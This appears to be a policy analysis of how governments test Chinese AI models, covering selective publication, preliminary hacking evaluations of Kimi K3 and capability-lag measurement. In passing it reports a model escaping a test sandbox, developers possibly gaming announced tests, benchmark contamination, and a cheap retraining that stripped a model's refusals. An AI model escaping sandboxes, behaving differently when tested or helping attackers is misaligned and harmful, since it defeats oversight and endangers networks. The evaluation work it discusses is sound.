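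Suppose a government tests eight Chinese models that all truly lag the American leaders by six months. If the measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard error of two months, roughly a third of the measurements will be off by more than two months. Sorted from largest to smallest, the eight measured lags will on average be 8.8, 7.7, 6.9, 6.3, 5.7, 5.1, 4.3 and 3.2 months.

The average of all eight results is six months, which is correct. But if the government publishes only the three largest, the public sees an average of about 7.8 months, which exaggerates the lag by 30% even though each figure was honestly measured. The five unpublished results average about 4.9 months. If the government published only the three smallest, the lag would appear to be 4.2 months.

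The exaggeration grows with the number of unpublished tests. The three largest of 20 such measurements would average about 8.9 months. More precise testing reduces the exaggeration. With a standard error of one month, the three largest of eight measurements would average about 6.9 months.

If the government had named all eight models before testing them, it could still have published only three results. But readers would have known that five were missing, and they could have asked for them or trusted the average less.

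Without such a list, outsiders cannot estimate the size of the problem. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST, and by then it had published results for five foreign models. Many of the evaluations involved American developers, including some of unreleased models, and those companies would expect confidentiality. Readers therefore cannot tell from the total how many foreign models CAISI tested without publishing the results.

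Governments can also be selective about what they test for. Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, complained in his August letter that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. He was relying on press reports and is a political opponent of the administration, but the Kimi K3 assessment fits his complaint. It covers only hacking, although the Action Plan had asked for evaluations of censorship. If CAISI had announced a standard set of subjects for every Chinese model, it would have had to explain why it dropped one.

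Announcing tests in advance works only if the government does not yet know the results and announces every model it tests. Outsiders cannot easily check either condition. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it privately, so a government could test eight models and then announce only the three with the most convenient scores. A public rule for which models to announce makes this harder. If a government promised to name, within a week of release, every Chinese model that passed a certain score on a public benchmark, it would have little time to test privately and could not leave a model out without breaking its promise.

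### Lessons from medicine

Medical researchers faced the same problem with drug trials, and their main remedy was to register trials in advance. In a 2008 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Erick Turner and colleagues compared published trials of 12 antidepressants with the records of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA had a complete list of 74 studies, because companies had to register trials that they wanted to use in support of an application. It judged 38 of these studies positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the other 36, journals published three as negative and 11 in a form that made them look positive, and 22 were never published. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA judged 51% of all the trials positive. The published trials exaggerated the drugs' effect by about a third.

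The FDA's list did not prevent the selective publication, because few people outside the agency used it. But it later allowed Turner's team to measure the problem.

Some evidence suggests that public registration also changes results. In a 2015 *PLOS ONE* paper, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials of heart treatments funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 57% found a significant benefit. Of the 25 published afterwards, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 8% did. Registration may explain only part of the drop, because other things also changed over those decades, such as the quality of the treatments that new drugs were compared with.

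Registration works less well when nobody enforces it. In a 2019 study, Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in leading medical journals with the plans researchers had filed beforehand, and found that only nine had reported exactly the outcomes planned. In 2020 Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Goldacre reported in *The Lancet* that researchers had posted results on time for only 41% of trials covered by an American reporting law.

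A government that announces an AI test may therefore not publish the result or run the test it described. The Taiwanese and British cases are small-scale examples of this. Announcements are useful only if journalists, legislators or researchers later compare them with what the government published. This comparison is easier with AI than with medicine, because a researcher can run the missing test on an open-weight model, while repeating a drug trial is expensive.

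### Correcting errors and warning users

Supporters also argue that an announcement lets the developer correct mistakes. Developers know things that testers may not, such as which settings suit the model. AISI acknowledged it had probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them. Z.ai or DeepSeek might have been able to suggest improvements.

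But a private email to the developer would achieve the same thing. The useful step is to give the developer the draft results and time to respond, which a government can do whether or not it has told the public. This argument supports contacting the developer more than announcing the test publicly.

The claim that announcements warn users is weaker still. Before the test, the government has no findings, so it can only say that it is curious or worried. That may be useful to a hospital or a bank that is about to adopt the model and could wait a month for the results. Without a date, though, a cautious buyer doesn't know how long to wait. The Japanese advice had this problem because it told officials to hold off until concerns were resolved but didn't say when or how that would happen.

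### Whether notice lets the developer prepare

The most serious objection is that a developer who knows about a test could prepare for it, though whether this is possible depends on how the testers get access to the model.

Once testers have downloaded a model's weights, the developer cannot change that copy in response to an announcement. Testers can publish a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, so that others can confirm they are testing the same copy.

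With a hosted model, however, the developer could add a filter for the subject the government has named, or recognise the testers' accounts and treat them more strictly than other accounts. The announcement would have done some good if the developer made the model safer for everyone, but the results would be misleading if it made changes only for the testers or removed them a week later.

Developers can also change an open-weight model before releasing it if a test is announced too early. AISI announced its plan to test Kimi K3 about a week before the weights were due, so Moonshot could in principle have changed them. A week is probably too short to make a model much better at hacking, and Moonshot had little reason to make it worse. It could have trained the model to refuse some harmful requests, but users could probably have undone that. The risk grows with the length of the notice and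 with how much the test concerns safeguards.

Inspections of drug factories show that advance notice can greatly affect the results when the other party controls the site. The US Government Accountability Office told Congress in December 2019 that the FDA usually gave foreign factories up to 12 weeks' notice of an inspection, while its inspections of American factories were almost always unannounced. In 2014 and 2015 the FDA tried inspecting Indian factories with little or no notice. The journalist Katherine Eban reported in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections ending in the FDA's most serious classification rose by almost 60%. Surprise may not account for all of that increase, because the FDA did not assign factories to the trial at random and its inspectors may have been more suspicious to begin with.

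In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced inspections abroad. It also said it had found serious problems at foreign sites more than twice as often as at American ones, even though the foreign sites had been able to prepare. So advance notice lets sites hide some problems but not all of them.

In some places notice seems to make no difference. In a randomised trial in Danish public hospitals, published in 2017, Lars Ehlers and colleagues found that surprise inspections did not uncover significantly more problems than announced ones. Hospitals may find it hard to change their routines for a few days, while a factory can clean a room or throw away records. By this reasoning, a hosted model is more like the factory, because its owner can change it quickly and without anyone seeing. A downloaded model is more like a pill that the inspector has already bought from a pharmacy, because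 the owner can no longer change that copy.

A government loses little by announcing a test of an open-weight model as soon as it has downloaded the files. For a hosted model, announcing the test before there are results helps avoid suspicion of selective publication, but it also gives the developer a chance to prepare.

A sealed plan would resolve most of this conflict. The testers would write down the model, the method and the date, and publish only a checksum of the document, which reveals nothing about the plan. After the test they would publish the document, and anyone could recalculate the checksum to confirm that nobody had changed it. The government could still seal eight plans and open only three, but the public would see five unopened ones and could ask about them. Testers could also repeat the test after the announcement. If the model behaved much better the second time, that would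 also be worth reporting.

### Harm before any finding, and revealing what worries the state

An announcement may also damage a company that has done nothing wrong. People tend to assume that a government has a reason for testing one product and not another. Customers may leave, and the share price of a listed company such as Z.ai could fall. If the test later finds no problems, few newspapers will report that.

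A privacy regulator's scrutiny of DeepSeek in South Korea is a partial example, since it did not involve a model test. DeepSeek suspended its service there on February 15, 2025, to improve its compliance with the country's privacy law, according to The Korea Times (2025). It was not yet known whether the company had transferred user data illegally. DeepSeek made the decision itself and said it planned to return, but it lost users in the meantime because of scrutiny alone.

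An announcement does more harm the more unusual it is. Taiwan's ministry named one Chinese company that it had already banned, so people could reasonably read the announcement as an accusation. Being named would have meant much less if the ministry had said it was testing the ten most popular models in Taiwan, including American ones. A rule for choosing models therefore protects developers as well as the government's reputation, though in Taiwan's case the ban had probably done most of the damage already.

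Governments may also worry that an announcement reveals what they fear, and perhaps which weaknesses they are trying to protect. This is a good reason not to publish a detailed plan for testing whether a model can attack a particular kind of power station, but a poor reason to keep the general subject secret. For example, Taiwan's ministry revealed that it cared about data leaks and misinformation, but this was already clear from the news.

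Testers do need to keep the questions secret, for a different reason. Models "overfit" to widely shared tests, Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop, meaning that they learn to do well on those questions without getting better at the underlying task. GLM-5.2 scored well below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had written itself and that could not have been in GLM-5.2's training data. A government can be open about its method in the way Scale was with its chemistry benchmark, disclosing the subject, the number of questions and who reviewed them, but not the data. An announcement with that much detail would let the public know what a government is testing for without giving the developer anything to train on.

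## What a preliminary evaluation is and what it can show

A preliminary evaluation is a quick test on a few benchmarks, published with a warning that it is incomplete. Governments run one when a new model attracts so much attention that officials want a measurement within days. The clearest example is the joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI, published seven days after the model's release.

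### How it differs from other test results

| Kind of result | Who runs the tests | When | Example | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | The company that built the model | At release | Z.ai's hacking scores for GLM-5.3 | The company chooses what to report |
| Pre-deployment evaluation | Government testers, with the developer's help | Before release | The British-American test of OpenAI's o1 in 2024 | The developer has to agree |
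| Preliminary evaluation | Government or independent testers | Often within days of release | Kimi K3 | Few tests and little time to adjust the setup |
| Full report | Government or independent testers | Weeks or months after release | CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 | People are already using the model |

A full report covers much more than a preliminary evaluation. The preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 consists of two hacking tests. For its full report on GLM-5.2, CAISI ran nine capability benchmarks in hacking, software engineering, science and mathematics, and separate tests of agent hijacking and safeguards. It also had time to check that it was running the model correctly, by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. For the mathematics questions it used a prompt from Z.ai, without which the scores were 5–10% lower.

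Developers publish results first, but they can leave out whole subjects. Z.ai, for example, reported no hacking scores for GLM-5.2. If the developer hasn't agreed to a test before release, a preliminary evaluation may be a government's only independent evidence about a model's hacking ability in the first week after it comes out.

### Why the institutes ran only two tests on Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. That day, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported alarm in Silicon Valley and Washington at how quickly China seemed to be catching up. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on July 23, when Kimi K3 was still available only as a hosted model and the deadline for releasing its weights was four days away.

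UK AISI and CAISI attributed their narrow choice of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" and did not elaborate. One plausible reason is secrecy. CAISI could not run the model on its own servers until Moonshot released the weights, so the host could have seen any private questions. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because one of the two tests was UK AISI's own simulated network. The host may also have limited how fast testers could use the model, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and is expensive to run.

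### What the two tests measure

The first test, *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), measures how well a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. It uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model gets a vulnerable copy of V8, a short description and the patch that fixes the problem. The model doesn't have to find an unknown flaw, so its task is closer to that of a criminal who reads about a security update and attacks people who haven't installed it.

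These are hard targets. Under a Google programme, the first researcher to submit a working attack on the current version of V8 with one of these flaws can earn $10,000. Lee and Brumley gave each model 300 turns per flaw, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. A model earns up to 16 flags per flaw, in five levels:

- running the faulty code (2 flags)
- triggering the flaw, for example by making the program crash (3 flags)
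- reading and changing memory inside V8's protective sandbox (4 flags)
- reading and changing memory outside the sandbox (5 flags)
- taking control of the program (2 flags)

The last flag is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can make the program run any code they like. Software checks each flag, using random values for the memory tests so that a model cannot pass by guessing or claiming success. CAISI reports the percentage of available flags that a model captures.

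The second test is The Last Ones, the simulated company network from UK AISI's earlier work. It has about 20 computers on four connected subnetworks. Testers give the model initial access, and it has to work through 32 steps to complete the attack. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts, each with up to 100 million tokens. Unlike a real company network, this one has no defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off alarms.

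### The results

The table combines the published results with the more precise ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest American models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 24.4% | 76.2% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on the simulated network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

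Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Four publicly available closed models had already completed the same attack, the best two in six and seven attempts out of ten.

Kimi K3's ExploitBench score of 32.2% equals about five flags per flaw, compared with four for GLM-5.2 and 12 for the American models. A model would get five flags for running the faulty code and triggering the flaw but getting no further. Kimi K3 probably did better than that on some flaws and worse on others, but on average it stopped around the point where a flaw becomes useful to an attacker.

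The leading public models were in much the same position a few months before this result of zero out of 41. In May, Lee and Brumley found that none of eight publicly available models achieved full code execution in their standard setup. One of them, GPT-5.5, achieved it on a single flaw when it ran inside its developer's command-line tool. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not public, succeeded on 18 flaws. The assessment does not name the American models it used for comparison.

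For these tests, the institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do, to measure the models' full abilities. Kimi K3's safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. The results therefore show that Kimi K3 is less skilled than the best American models, but not that it is less useful to a criminal.

### How much could be chance

The institutes used 41 tasks in one test and ten attempts in the other, so luck could have affected the results. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, which for a success rate is roughly the range of true rates that could easily have produced the observed result.

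If Kimi K3 has the same true chance *p* of achieving code execution on every flaw, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 41 fail is (1 − *p*)^41. If *p* were 8.6%, this would happen only 2.5% of the time, the usual cut-off for one end of a 95% interval. So the data are compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 9%. Someone who only wants an upper limit can use a 5% cut-off, which puts the limit at about 7%.

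The limit holds for the average success rate even if some flaws are easier than others, because uneven difficulty makes 41 failures even less likely for the same average. It matters more that the attempts were independent. If a problem with the host or the software had held the model back on every task, we would learn little more from 41 failures than from one. The limit also applies only to flaws like these, in a browser that Google defends unusually well, and not to an old server that a company forgot to update.

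Even so, chance is very unlikely to explain the gap on this test. A model that succeeded on 20 of 41 flaws would have a confidence interval of roughly 33% to 65%, and the lower end of that range is far above Kimi K3's upper limit. The code execution results don't distinguish Kimi K3 from GLM-5.2, since both scored zero.

The network results are much less certain. Under the same assumptions, the interval for one success in ten attempts runs from about 0.3% to 45%, which overlaps with the interval for six successes in ten, about 26% to 88%. If two equally good models had seven successes between them in 20 attempts, a split at least as uneven as one and six would occur about 6% of the time. The completed runs alone are therefore only moderate evidence that Kimi K3 is worse than the best American models.

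The average number of steps is more informative because it uses all ten attempts, but a single run can still change it. Kimi K3 averaged about 17 steps across its ten attempts, but about 15 without the successful one, which completed all 32. The steps also differ in difficulty, so reaching step 17 doesn't mean a model has done 17/32 of the work.

The width of the interval matters because attackers can try repeatedly. An attacker who made 20 attempts would have about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once if the true success rate were 0.3%, and an 88% chance if it were 10%. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, found most companies offering Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens. At that price, a full attempt of 100 million tokens would cost around $300, depending on discounts for repeated text and on how much the model writes. On a real network, though, failed attempts might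 alert the defenders.

### Errors that confidence intervals leave out

Confidence intervals do not cover mistakes in how testers set up a test. Most of the likely mistakes would have made Kimi K3 look weaker than it is. UK AISI acknowledges that it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, and the same may be true here. The token limit could also have lowered Kimi K3's results. A model that thinks at length before each action may run out of tokens while it still has approaches to try, and an attacker could pay for more tokens.

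The choice of tests may have had a larger effect. On short hacking tasks in UK AISI's earlier study, GLM-5.2 matched an American model released four months before it, but on the simulated network it only matched one released almost seven months before it. AISI treated the network results as weaker evidence because they came from a small set of simulated networks. It also warned that such results don't show whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or because it struggled to carry out a long plan. The Kimi K3 assessment used one benchmark and one network, without the 70 short tasks.

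Some errors could have made Kimi K3 look stronger than it is. ExploitBench's software and the records of earlier models' attempts are public, so Moonshot could have trained on them, deliberately or not. Models can also get around a test's rules. The research firm Frontier Security later said that Kimi K3 had escaped a test environment developed by UK AISI and reached information outside it, according to *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model escapes testing sandbox*, a Reuters story in Business Standard. That was a different test, and there is no public evidence that Kimi K3 did the same in July.

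Leaving cheating aside, a quick test is better at showing what a model can do than what it can't. One completed attack proves that Kimi K3 can carry it out, while forty-one failures show only that it didn't achieve code execution in that setup, on those days, with that much computing power. A more patient tester or a determined criminal might get further.

### Two scores for GLM-5.2

CAISI's July 8 report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench. The July 23 assessment gives it 24.4% on the same benchmark, and the institutes did not explain the difference.

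The three-point difference between the earlier and later scores could be chance, because CAISI probably underestimated the error in its tests. It reported a standard error of 0.9 points for the earlier score, which means that repeated tests should usually land within a point or so of each other. If the later score had a similar error, a three-point difference would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. But 0.9 is almost exactly what you would get by treating each of the 16 flags on 41 flaws, over three runs, as independent, and the errors for the three American models in the report fit the same pattern. If this inference about CAISI's method is right, CAISI has overstated its precision. The flags are not independent, because a model that cannot trigger a flaw will not capture any of the harder flags either.

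If the true errors were twice as large, a difference of three points would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. In its work on short hacking tasks, UK AISI avoids this problem by resampling both whole tasks and runs a thousand times and measuring how much the result varies.

The setup may also have changed. CAISI had written its own version of ExploitBench using Inspect, UK AISI's open-source testing software. It had also switched on AutoNudge, a feature that, judging by its name, prompts a stalled model to keep going. Lee and Brumley found that coaching a model mid-task helps some models and harms others. If the joint team used different settings, ran the model on different servers or fixed a software fault, the score could easily have changed by three points.

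The discrepancy doesn't undermine the main findings, since Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 by 7.8 points and trailed the American average by 44. But it makes combining figures from the two documents risky. Comparing Kimi K3's score from July 23 with GLM-5.2's from July 8 would increase the lead to 10.8 points, for reasons that may have nothing to do with either model.

### How officials and the press described the result

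The institutes put the comparison with American models first and Kimi K3's lead over GLM-5.2 second. In its blog summary, AISI said that Kimi K3 "trails leading US frontier closed weight models". Most coverage followed this order. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026), in the South China Morning Post, said that the research challenged Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models. The Russian headline *17 из 32. «Убийца Fable 5» эпично провалил экзамен на виртуального взломщика* (Antipov, 2026) says that Kimi K3, the supposed "killer" of Anthropic's Fable 5, "epically failed" its hacking exam.

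These stories emphasised what the assessment was least able to show. The evidence that Kimi K3 could do more than any earlier open-weight model also suggested that it would be more useful to attackers, who would soon be able to download it. TechInformed, however, led with the successful attack and called the assessment preliminary.

The warning became less prominent as other writers reused the result. When Moonshot released the weights, The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reported that a test by "the UK's Cyber Institute" had found the model far behind on hacking, without mentioning that the test was preliminary. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, used the Kimi K3 result to suggest that alarm about open models in general might be exaggerated. By then Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3. Axios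 reported that, by Z.ai's own account, the model's ExploitBench score trailed only those of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Z.ai compared. The July result for Kimi K3 was weak evidence of how the next open-weight model would perform.

Some readers also used the result to explain how Moonshot had built the model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of distillation, or training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder argued that the assessment supported him. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would pick up its general skills but not its hacking skills. This is possible, but a simpler explanation is that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities, by letting it practise, and Moonshot may have done less of this. The two tests don't show which explanation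 is right.

### What a quick answer was worth

The argument for speed is that later results would have come too late to inform decisions about using the model. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, and nobody could withdraw them after that. By that date, seven companies were already offering the model through the platform OpenRouter, according to Willison. If CAISI had taken as long as it did with GLM-5.2, its results would have appeared in mid-August, about three weeks after people started downloading the model.

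Security staff could have used the four days to install urgent updates and check which of their systems were exposed, but few organisations can fix a weak network in that time. Moonshot could have delayed releasing the weights, as Z.ai did three weeks later with GLM-5.3, but it kept to its schedule. Attackers could also use the hosted version from the first day.

The assessment was probably more useful for deciding how alarmed to be. Release-day reports had suggested that Kimi K3 might match the best American models. If it had matched them at hacking, officials would have had reason to treat the release as an emergency. The assessment found that it was clearly weaker, but better than anything people could already download, which helped officials choose a proportionate response and decide how much more testing the model needed. Whether GLM-5.2 scored 21% or 24% makes little difference to those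 decisions.

A quick test is much less suited to decisions that depend on small differences, such as whether a model falls just above or below a legal threshold. The institutes acknowledged this for their overall estimate of Kimi K3's hacking ability, which has a wider margin of error than their estimates for the other models because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

The danger of a quick evaluation is that it can falsely reassure people. If Kimi K3 is much better at hacking than the two tests suggested, a hospital that read the headlines might have put off security work it needed, whereas an overestimate would have led to some unnecessary work. Because quick tests tend to underestimate models, a testing body should begin its summary with what the model managed to do and make clear that the model's failures are provisional findings.

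### What happened afterwards

The web page with the assessment is marked "Updated August 12, 2026" but does not explain what changed. The main figures match those that newspapers reported in July. The text still describes the weights as due by July 27, although Moonshot had released them more than two weeks before the update. NIST's website also recorded an edit on July 23, about five hours after publication. A preliminary evaluation is more likely than most documents to need corrections, so a short list of changes would help readers who have already quoted it.

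Neither institute appears to have published a follow-up, so the preliminary result is still the most complete official account of the model's hacking ability. Other people have tested the model on different questions. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) compared Moonshot's hosted version with a copy of the released weights on another company's servers. This is the right comparison for checking whether the July results, which came from a hosted model, apply to the downloaded weights. But the hosted version had reasoning switched on and a filter active, while the copy had neither, so it is hard to say what caused any difference between them. The audit is also one person's work and does not repeat the two government tests.

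An independent study of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.5, shows what testers can learn once they have the weights. The study was also preliminary but covered far more subjects. The researchers came from the AI safety organisation Constellation, the Anthropic Fellows Program, Brown University, Imperial College London and five other institutions. According to *Kimi K2.5*, a summary in an automated newsletter, they found the model about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 but less likely to refuse requests for dangerous material. It also scored higher on misaligned behaviour, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it.

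In the most striking result, one tester retrained the model and cut its refusal rate from 100% to 5% with little loss of ability. This took about ten hours and less than $500 of computing power. Some of the researchers belonged to a programme run by Anthropic, which competes with Moonshot, but other laboratories can repeat the experiment on the same weights.

UK AISI and CAISI could not have run this experiment on Kimi K3 in July, because retraining a model requires its weights. They could report only that the safeguards had failed to stop the model from attempting the attacks in their tests. They published no tests of other subjects, such as biological weapons. If the hosted version had refused requests on those subjects, that would have been weak evidence of how safe the model would be four days later, when people could download it and retrain it for a few hundred dollars.

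## How testers measure the gap between foreign and domestic models

Testers usually express the gap between a foreign model and the best domestic models as a capability lag, which is how many months earlier the domestic models reached the same level. If a Chinese model has a lag of six months, the best American models could do six months ago what it can do today.

Officials like this measure because they can plan around it. UK AISI treats the lag in hacking skill as preparation time, when defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally skilled model without the safeguards. The lag also matters to the American debate about slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that when Qian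 asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

To calculate a lag, testers have to combine many scores into one measure of ability and then find when the leading models reached the same level. Their choices at each step can change the result by months.

### Turning many scores into one number

CAISI uses an approach based on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. When students take different exams, their raw marks are hard to compare, because 70% on a difficult exam may be better than 80% on an easy one. Item response theory solves this by jointly estimating each student's ability and each question's difficulty from which questions each student got right. CAISI treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

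It uses the simplest version of the theory, in which the chance that model *i* solves task *j* depends only on the model's ability (θ) minus the task's difficulty (δ):

p = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. The chance approaches 100% as ability rises above difficulty, and zero as it falls below. Software searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results. This lets CAISI compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, as long as results from other models connect those benchmarks. For its chart of overall capabilities in the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI combined the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks, including several older benchmarks for which it reported no GLM-5.2 score.

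CAISI sets the scale so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a model that solves 60% of tasks has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5.

Suppose a second model is 300 points behind that one. Its odds of solving a task of the same difficulty are lower by a factor of 10^(300/400), or about 5.6, so they are 1.5 / 5.6 = 0.27. The second model therefore solves 0.27 / 1.27, or about 21%, of these tasks, a gap of 39 percentage points.

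The same 300-point gap produces a much smaller difference in scores on easy tasks. If the leader solves 99% of them, the second model still solves about 95%. The mathematics benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report therefore add little information about the gap, because all five models in the table, Chinese and American, scored 95% or more on all three.

The method's main weakness is that it gives each model a single ability score for all tasks. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a score in between, which describes neither skill. CAISI partly deals with this by fitting a separate scale for hacking.

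### The results for three Chinese models

CAISI did not calculate a lag for Kimi K2 Thinking, which it evaluated in late 2025, but the scores allow a rough estimate. OpenAI's GPT-5, then three months old, beat it on seven of eight benchmarks, including one hacking test by 73.5% to 40.0%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, more than five months old, also beat it on hacking and software engineering. But Kimi K2 Thinking clearly beat Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions and in mathematics, where it won one test by 84.3% to 66.7%. So it was more than five months behind in some skills and less than that in others. CAISI described the model as a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 that still trailed the leading American models, which is fair but leaves out the differences between skills.

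For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI published abilities on its scale:

| Model | Ability (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 1260 | ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 999 | ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 | ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini (OpenAI) | 749 | ± 46 |

OpenAI and DeepSeek released GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro within a day of each other. The 460-point gap between them means that on a task GPT-5.5 solves half the time, V4 Pro would succeed about 7% of the time. CAISI found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which was then about eight months old, so it reported a lag of about eight months.

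These figures also allow a rough conversion from points to months. If V4 Pro matched GPT-5, the American frontier rose by about 460 points in eight months, or 50 to 60 points a month. The 28-point confidence interval on V4 Pro's score therefore equals only about half a month of progress. But that interval covers only the random error from using a limited number of tasks. It does not cover the choice of tasks, which matters more.

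CAISI's July report on GLM-5.2 named the American models that performed similarly but did not state the gap in months. Overall, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so it was about six months behind. In hacking, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, so the lag was about four months.

China may have cut the gap from eight months to six between April and June, but CAISI changed its benchmarks in between. The V4 Pro evaluation included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, on which V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The GLM-5.2 report does not include it. CAISI weighted its five subject areas equally in the V4 Pro evaluation, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only benchmark in its area, so it counted as much as all three mathematics benchmarks together. If GLM-5.2 is as weak at these puzzles as V4 Pro, the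 same benchmarks would have given it a longer lag.

### How the choice of benchmark moves the gap

The GLM-5.2 report shows how much the measured gap depends on the benchmark. The table compares GLM-5.2 with Claude Mythos Preview, the strongest Anthropic model in the report. The last column gives the difference in scores, converted to points on CAISI's scale as in the worked example above.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Approximate gap in points |
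|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench (private) | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7% | 80.1% | 300 |
| ExploitBench (public) | Turning software flaws into attacks | 21.4% | 57.2% | 275 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (public) | Hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 65.6% | 190 |
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | Repairing faults in real software | 75.3% | 89.6% | 180 |
| FrontierScience (public) | Olympiad science problems | 74.5% | 83.0% | 90 |
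| GPQA-Diamond (public) | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4% | 92.9% | 35 |

The points in the table are probably too low because the conversion assumes that all tasks in a benchmark are equally difficult. When difficulty varies, average scores understate the difference in ability. For V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the same conversion gives at most about 290 points on any benchmark without a perfect score, compared with CAISI's fitted gap of 460. The ranking of the benchmarks is more reliable than the point values.

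The gap is 38 percentage points on PortBench and 14 on SWE-bench Verified, though both test software engineering. One likely reason is that SWE-bench Verified is public, so developers can train on its problems, while only CAISI has PortBench. Epoch AI also cites evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers optimise harder for the public ones. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, an article from a newsletter about open models, argues that Z.ai probably cares only slightly more about public benchmarks than OpenAI or Anthropic. It adds that the scores directly affect Z.ai's share price.

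American scores on public benchmarks may be inflated too. Between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models rose from 79% to 87% on the public SWE-bench Verified but stayed at about 60% on the private PortBench. Opus 4.8 also beat GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified but lost to it by 17 points on PortBench. So PortBench seems to measure a somewhat different skill, in which GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview are unusually strong. Contamination probably explains part of GLM-5.2's gap, but the report doesn't show how much.

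Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had a similar split on two public hacking benchmarks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reported the results of Z.ai's own tests. On CyberGym, which asks models to find flaws in source code and confirm them by triggering errors, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly better than Claude Mythos 5 at 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. Someone who read only the CyberGym result would conclude that the gap had closed.

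The measured gap also depends on the length of the task. GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on AISI's simulated network than on its short hacking tasks, and the difference was larger for V4 Pro. On the short tasks, V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On the network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and which AISI did not consider a leading model for hacking even when it was released. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks open-weight models sometimes look strong but generalise less well than closed ones. He has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but PortBench's results point the same way.

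### Settings that favour one side

Testers also have to decide how to run each model. Some of these decisions help the American models and others help the Chinese ones.

As in the Kimi K3 assessment, CAISI ran its capability tests on the American models without their system-level safeguards. This is the right way to compare the models' capabilities, though the scores overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the American ones. CAISI kept every model's trained refusals in place, which could have lowered GLM-5.2's scores, but the model never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks.

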